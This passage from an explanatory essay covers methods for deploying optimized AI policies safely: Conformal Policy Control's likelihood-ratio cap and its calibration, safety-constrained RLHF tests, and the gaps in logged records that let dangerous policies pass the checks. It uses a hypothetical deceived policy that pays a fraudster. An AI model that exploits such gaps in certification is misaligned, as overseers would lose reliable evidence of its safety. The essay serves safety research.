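The methods above choose a policy and then accept or reject it. In Conformal Policy Control, Prinster and colleagues start with a safe policy $h$ and an optimized policy $m$ that may be dangerous, and use records of the safe policy to decide how far to move from one toward the other. For a chosen number $\beta$, the policy they deploy gives each action a probability proportional to

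$$\min\big(m(a),\;\beta\,h(a)\big).$$

A very small $\beta$ reproduces the safe policy, and a very large $\beta$ reproduces the optimized policy. The table shows this for the earlier invoice, using an optimized policy that the fraudster has deceived.

| Action | Clerk | Optimized policy | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the reserve to the fraudster | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
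| Phone the supplier and negotiate | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Email the supplier to ask for a discount | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Pay in full | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Refuse to pay | 0.045999 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Rescaling the clipped probabilities to add up to 1 raises the cap on the likelihood ratio above $\beta$. At $\beta=10$ they add up to 0.24 before rescaling, so the disaster becomes 42 times as likely as it is for the clerk, instead of 10 times.

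Choosing $\beta$ requires records of the safe policy that were not used to train the optimized policy. Each record $i$ has a measured loss $l_i$ between 0 and some maximum $B$. The user sets a tolerance $\alpha$ for the average loss.

1. Start with a very small $\beta$.
2. Give each record a weight $w_i$, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the safe policy's.
3. Let $w_{\max}$ be the largest weight that the next, unseen action could have. Assume that this action will cause the maximum loss, and check whether

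$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,l_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha.$$

4. If it holds, raise $\beta$ and check again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last value that passed.

Stopping at the first failure matters because the estimated loss can fall again as $\beta$ rises further. A company that instead chose the largest $\beta$ that looked safe would be prone to the same winner's curse as best-of-$n$ selection.

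The system then acts by *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1,\beta h(a)/m(a))$, and draws again if it rejects the action. At $\beta=10$, it accepts 24% of all proposals but only one in 50,000 proposals to send the reserve. The method can handle long sequences because it never has to list all possible actions or compute the rescaling factor. When $\beta$ is small, it is usually faster to draw from the safe policy and reject some of its actions.

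### What the guarantee promises

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss on the next action is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. The result holds for a finite number of records and needs no model of how actions cause losses. It does need several other things:

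- The safe policy's true average loss must already be at most $\alpha$.
- Losses must have a maximum.
- Both policies must give some probability to the same actions, and the system must be able to compute those probabilities.
- The kinds of context that arrive must stay the same.

The proof also uses exact weights. These require too much computation after several rounds of improvement, so the researchers approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture, and estimate $w_{\max}$ from a sample.

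With $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guaranteed limit for a tolerance of 20% is 20.8%, so the extra term hardly matters. If the tolerance is one in a million, the same values give a limit of about 10,001 per million. Because the extra term is additive, it is much larger than the tolerance for a rare harm, just as a total variation distance would be.

The calibration step also sets a minimum number of records. If no record contains a loss, the weights add up to about $n$, so the check passes only if $w_{\max}/(n+w_{\max})$ is at most $\alpha$. With a largest weight of 42, the check requires about 800 records for a tolerance of 5% and about 42 million for one in a million.

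The guarantee applies only on average, over both contexts and calibration records. A tolerance of 5% would permit a method that picks a policy with a 50% failure rate one time in ten and a perfect policy otherwise. Thomas and colleagues' procedure instead limits how often it returns an unacceptable policy, but not how bad that policy can be. It also can only accept or reject a whole policy, while Conformal Policy Control can make a dangerous policy usable by rejecting some of its actions.

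### The three experiments

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested a related method that sets a filter instead of the cap on the policy. The filter removed low-confidence claims from GPT-3.5's answers to almost 5,000 medical questions. They tried 20 limits, from 0.5% to 10%, on the average share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method met every limit and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

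Another experiment used the cap to control which data a learner collects. The learner began with 48 examples and chose ten more from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical care. It tended to choose examples where its predictions were uncertain, and an artificial rule often marked these as infeasible. The cap kept infeasible choices at the 20% target while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

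In the hardest test, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial function that imitates protein design scored them. Some combinations of symbols were infeasible. Without the cap, the infeasible share of proposals rose above 80% over repeated rounds of training. The cap kept that share near the chosen tolerance. For some tolerances above 60%, it also slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

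These experiments show that the cap can hold a measured failure rate near a target while the system improves. But the failures were frequent and did little harm, and none of the safe policies in the tests came from records of a person's decisions. A tolerance above 60% makes sense for wasted proposals in a design search but is far higher than a payments office could accept.

### Safety tests for language models

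Part of the problem is easier for language models, because a developer can run a new model on stored prompts without deploying it. If something can score the responses, the test needs no importance weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train two scoring models on human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They then train a language model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a threshold. They compute an upper confidence limit on that average from held-out prompts and return the model only if the limit is low enough. Otherwise, the developer can go back to the base model.

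They ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each time with 1,000 training examples and a permitted failure rate of 10%. It never returned an unsafe model. Zero failures in 30 runs puts the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, so the test narrowly supports the guarantee. GPT-4 also compared the method's responses to 100 prompts with those of an earlier method that had no safety test. It rated the new method's responses less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

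The proof assumes that prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts and that the average harm score follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. A greater concern is that the threshold applies to the average score, so responses with negative scores can offset very harmful ones. If 1% of responses are extremely harmful and score +50 while the rest score −1, the average is −0.49 and the model meets a threshold of 0.

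The zero point of the harm score is also arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues train the harm scorer only on which of two responses is worse, and the training loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but could make a passing model fail. The certificate therefore needs a separate check that a score of 0 corresponds to an acceptable response.

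### What the records can't reveal

All these methods can miss a harm that the company doesn't measure. If a new policy sends confidential supplier details to strangers but the company measures only discounts and late payments, a larger sample just makes it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Importance weighting also requires knowing the clerk's probabilities. Suppose the company believes the clerk in the first example emails suppliers 5% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The weights double, and the estimate for the new policy rises from 0.30 to 0.60. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* covers the case where the learner must estimate the baseline, but estimates are least reliable for the rare actions that receive the largest weights. A company could avoid the problem by deploying an imitator first and calibrating later policies on its results, because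 a computer can log the imitator's exact probabilities. The imitator would then have to be safe enough to deploy first.

Information missing from the records can make a dangerous policy look harmless. In the earlier example, one invoice in a thousand is forged, and the clerk recognises it by the caller's voice, refuses it and pays the rest. The records leave out the voice, and every payment in them turned out well. A new policy that pays every invoice gets a weight of 1/0.999 for each recorded payment and zero for each refusal, so its estimated harm is zero. In use, it would pay every forgery, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

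The guarantees also assume that the world stays as it was when the clerk worked. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it changes, and note that companies often retrain advertising systems daily for this reason.

Rare disasters require the most data. Suppose the new policy always acts in a way that the clerk does in only 1% of tasks. Those records each get a weight of 100, and only they are evidence about the new policy. Under the $3/n$ rule, certifying a disaster rate of one in a million takes three million disaster-free records of those actions, and so 300 million records in total. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ needed the same number for the same limit, without using the outcomes of particular actions. For a disaster that has never happened, measuring outcomes therefore gives no tighter limit than the likelihood-ratio cap alone.

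Records of human decisions add a lot for common failures such as late payments, where they can show that a large departure from the clerk does no harm. Conformal Policy Control has an advantage because its cap also limits unmeasured harms. In the invoice example, if the company calibrates on late payments and arrives at $\beta=10$, the new policy is at most 42 times as likely as the clerk to send away the reserve, even if the records contain no such transfer.
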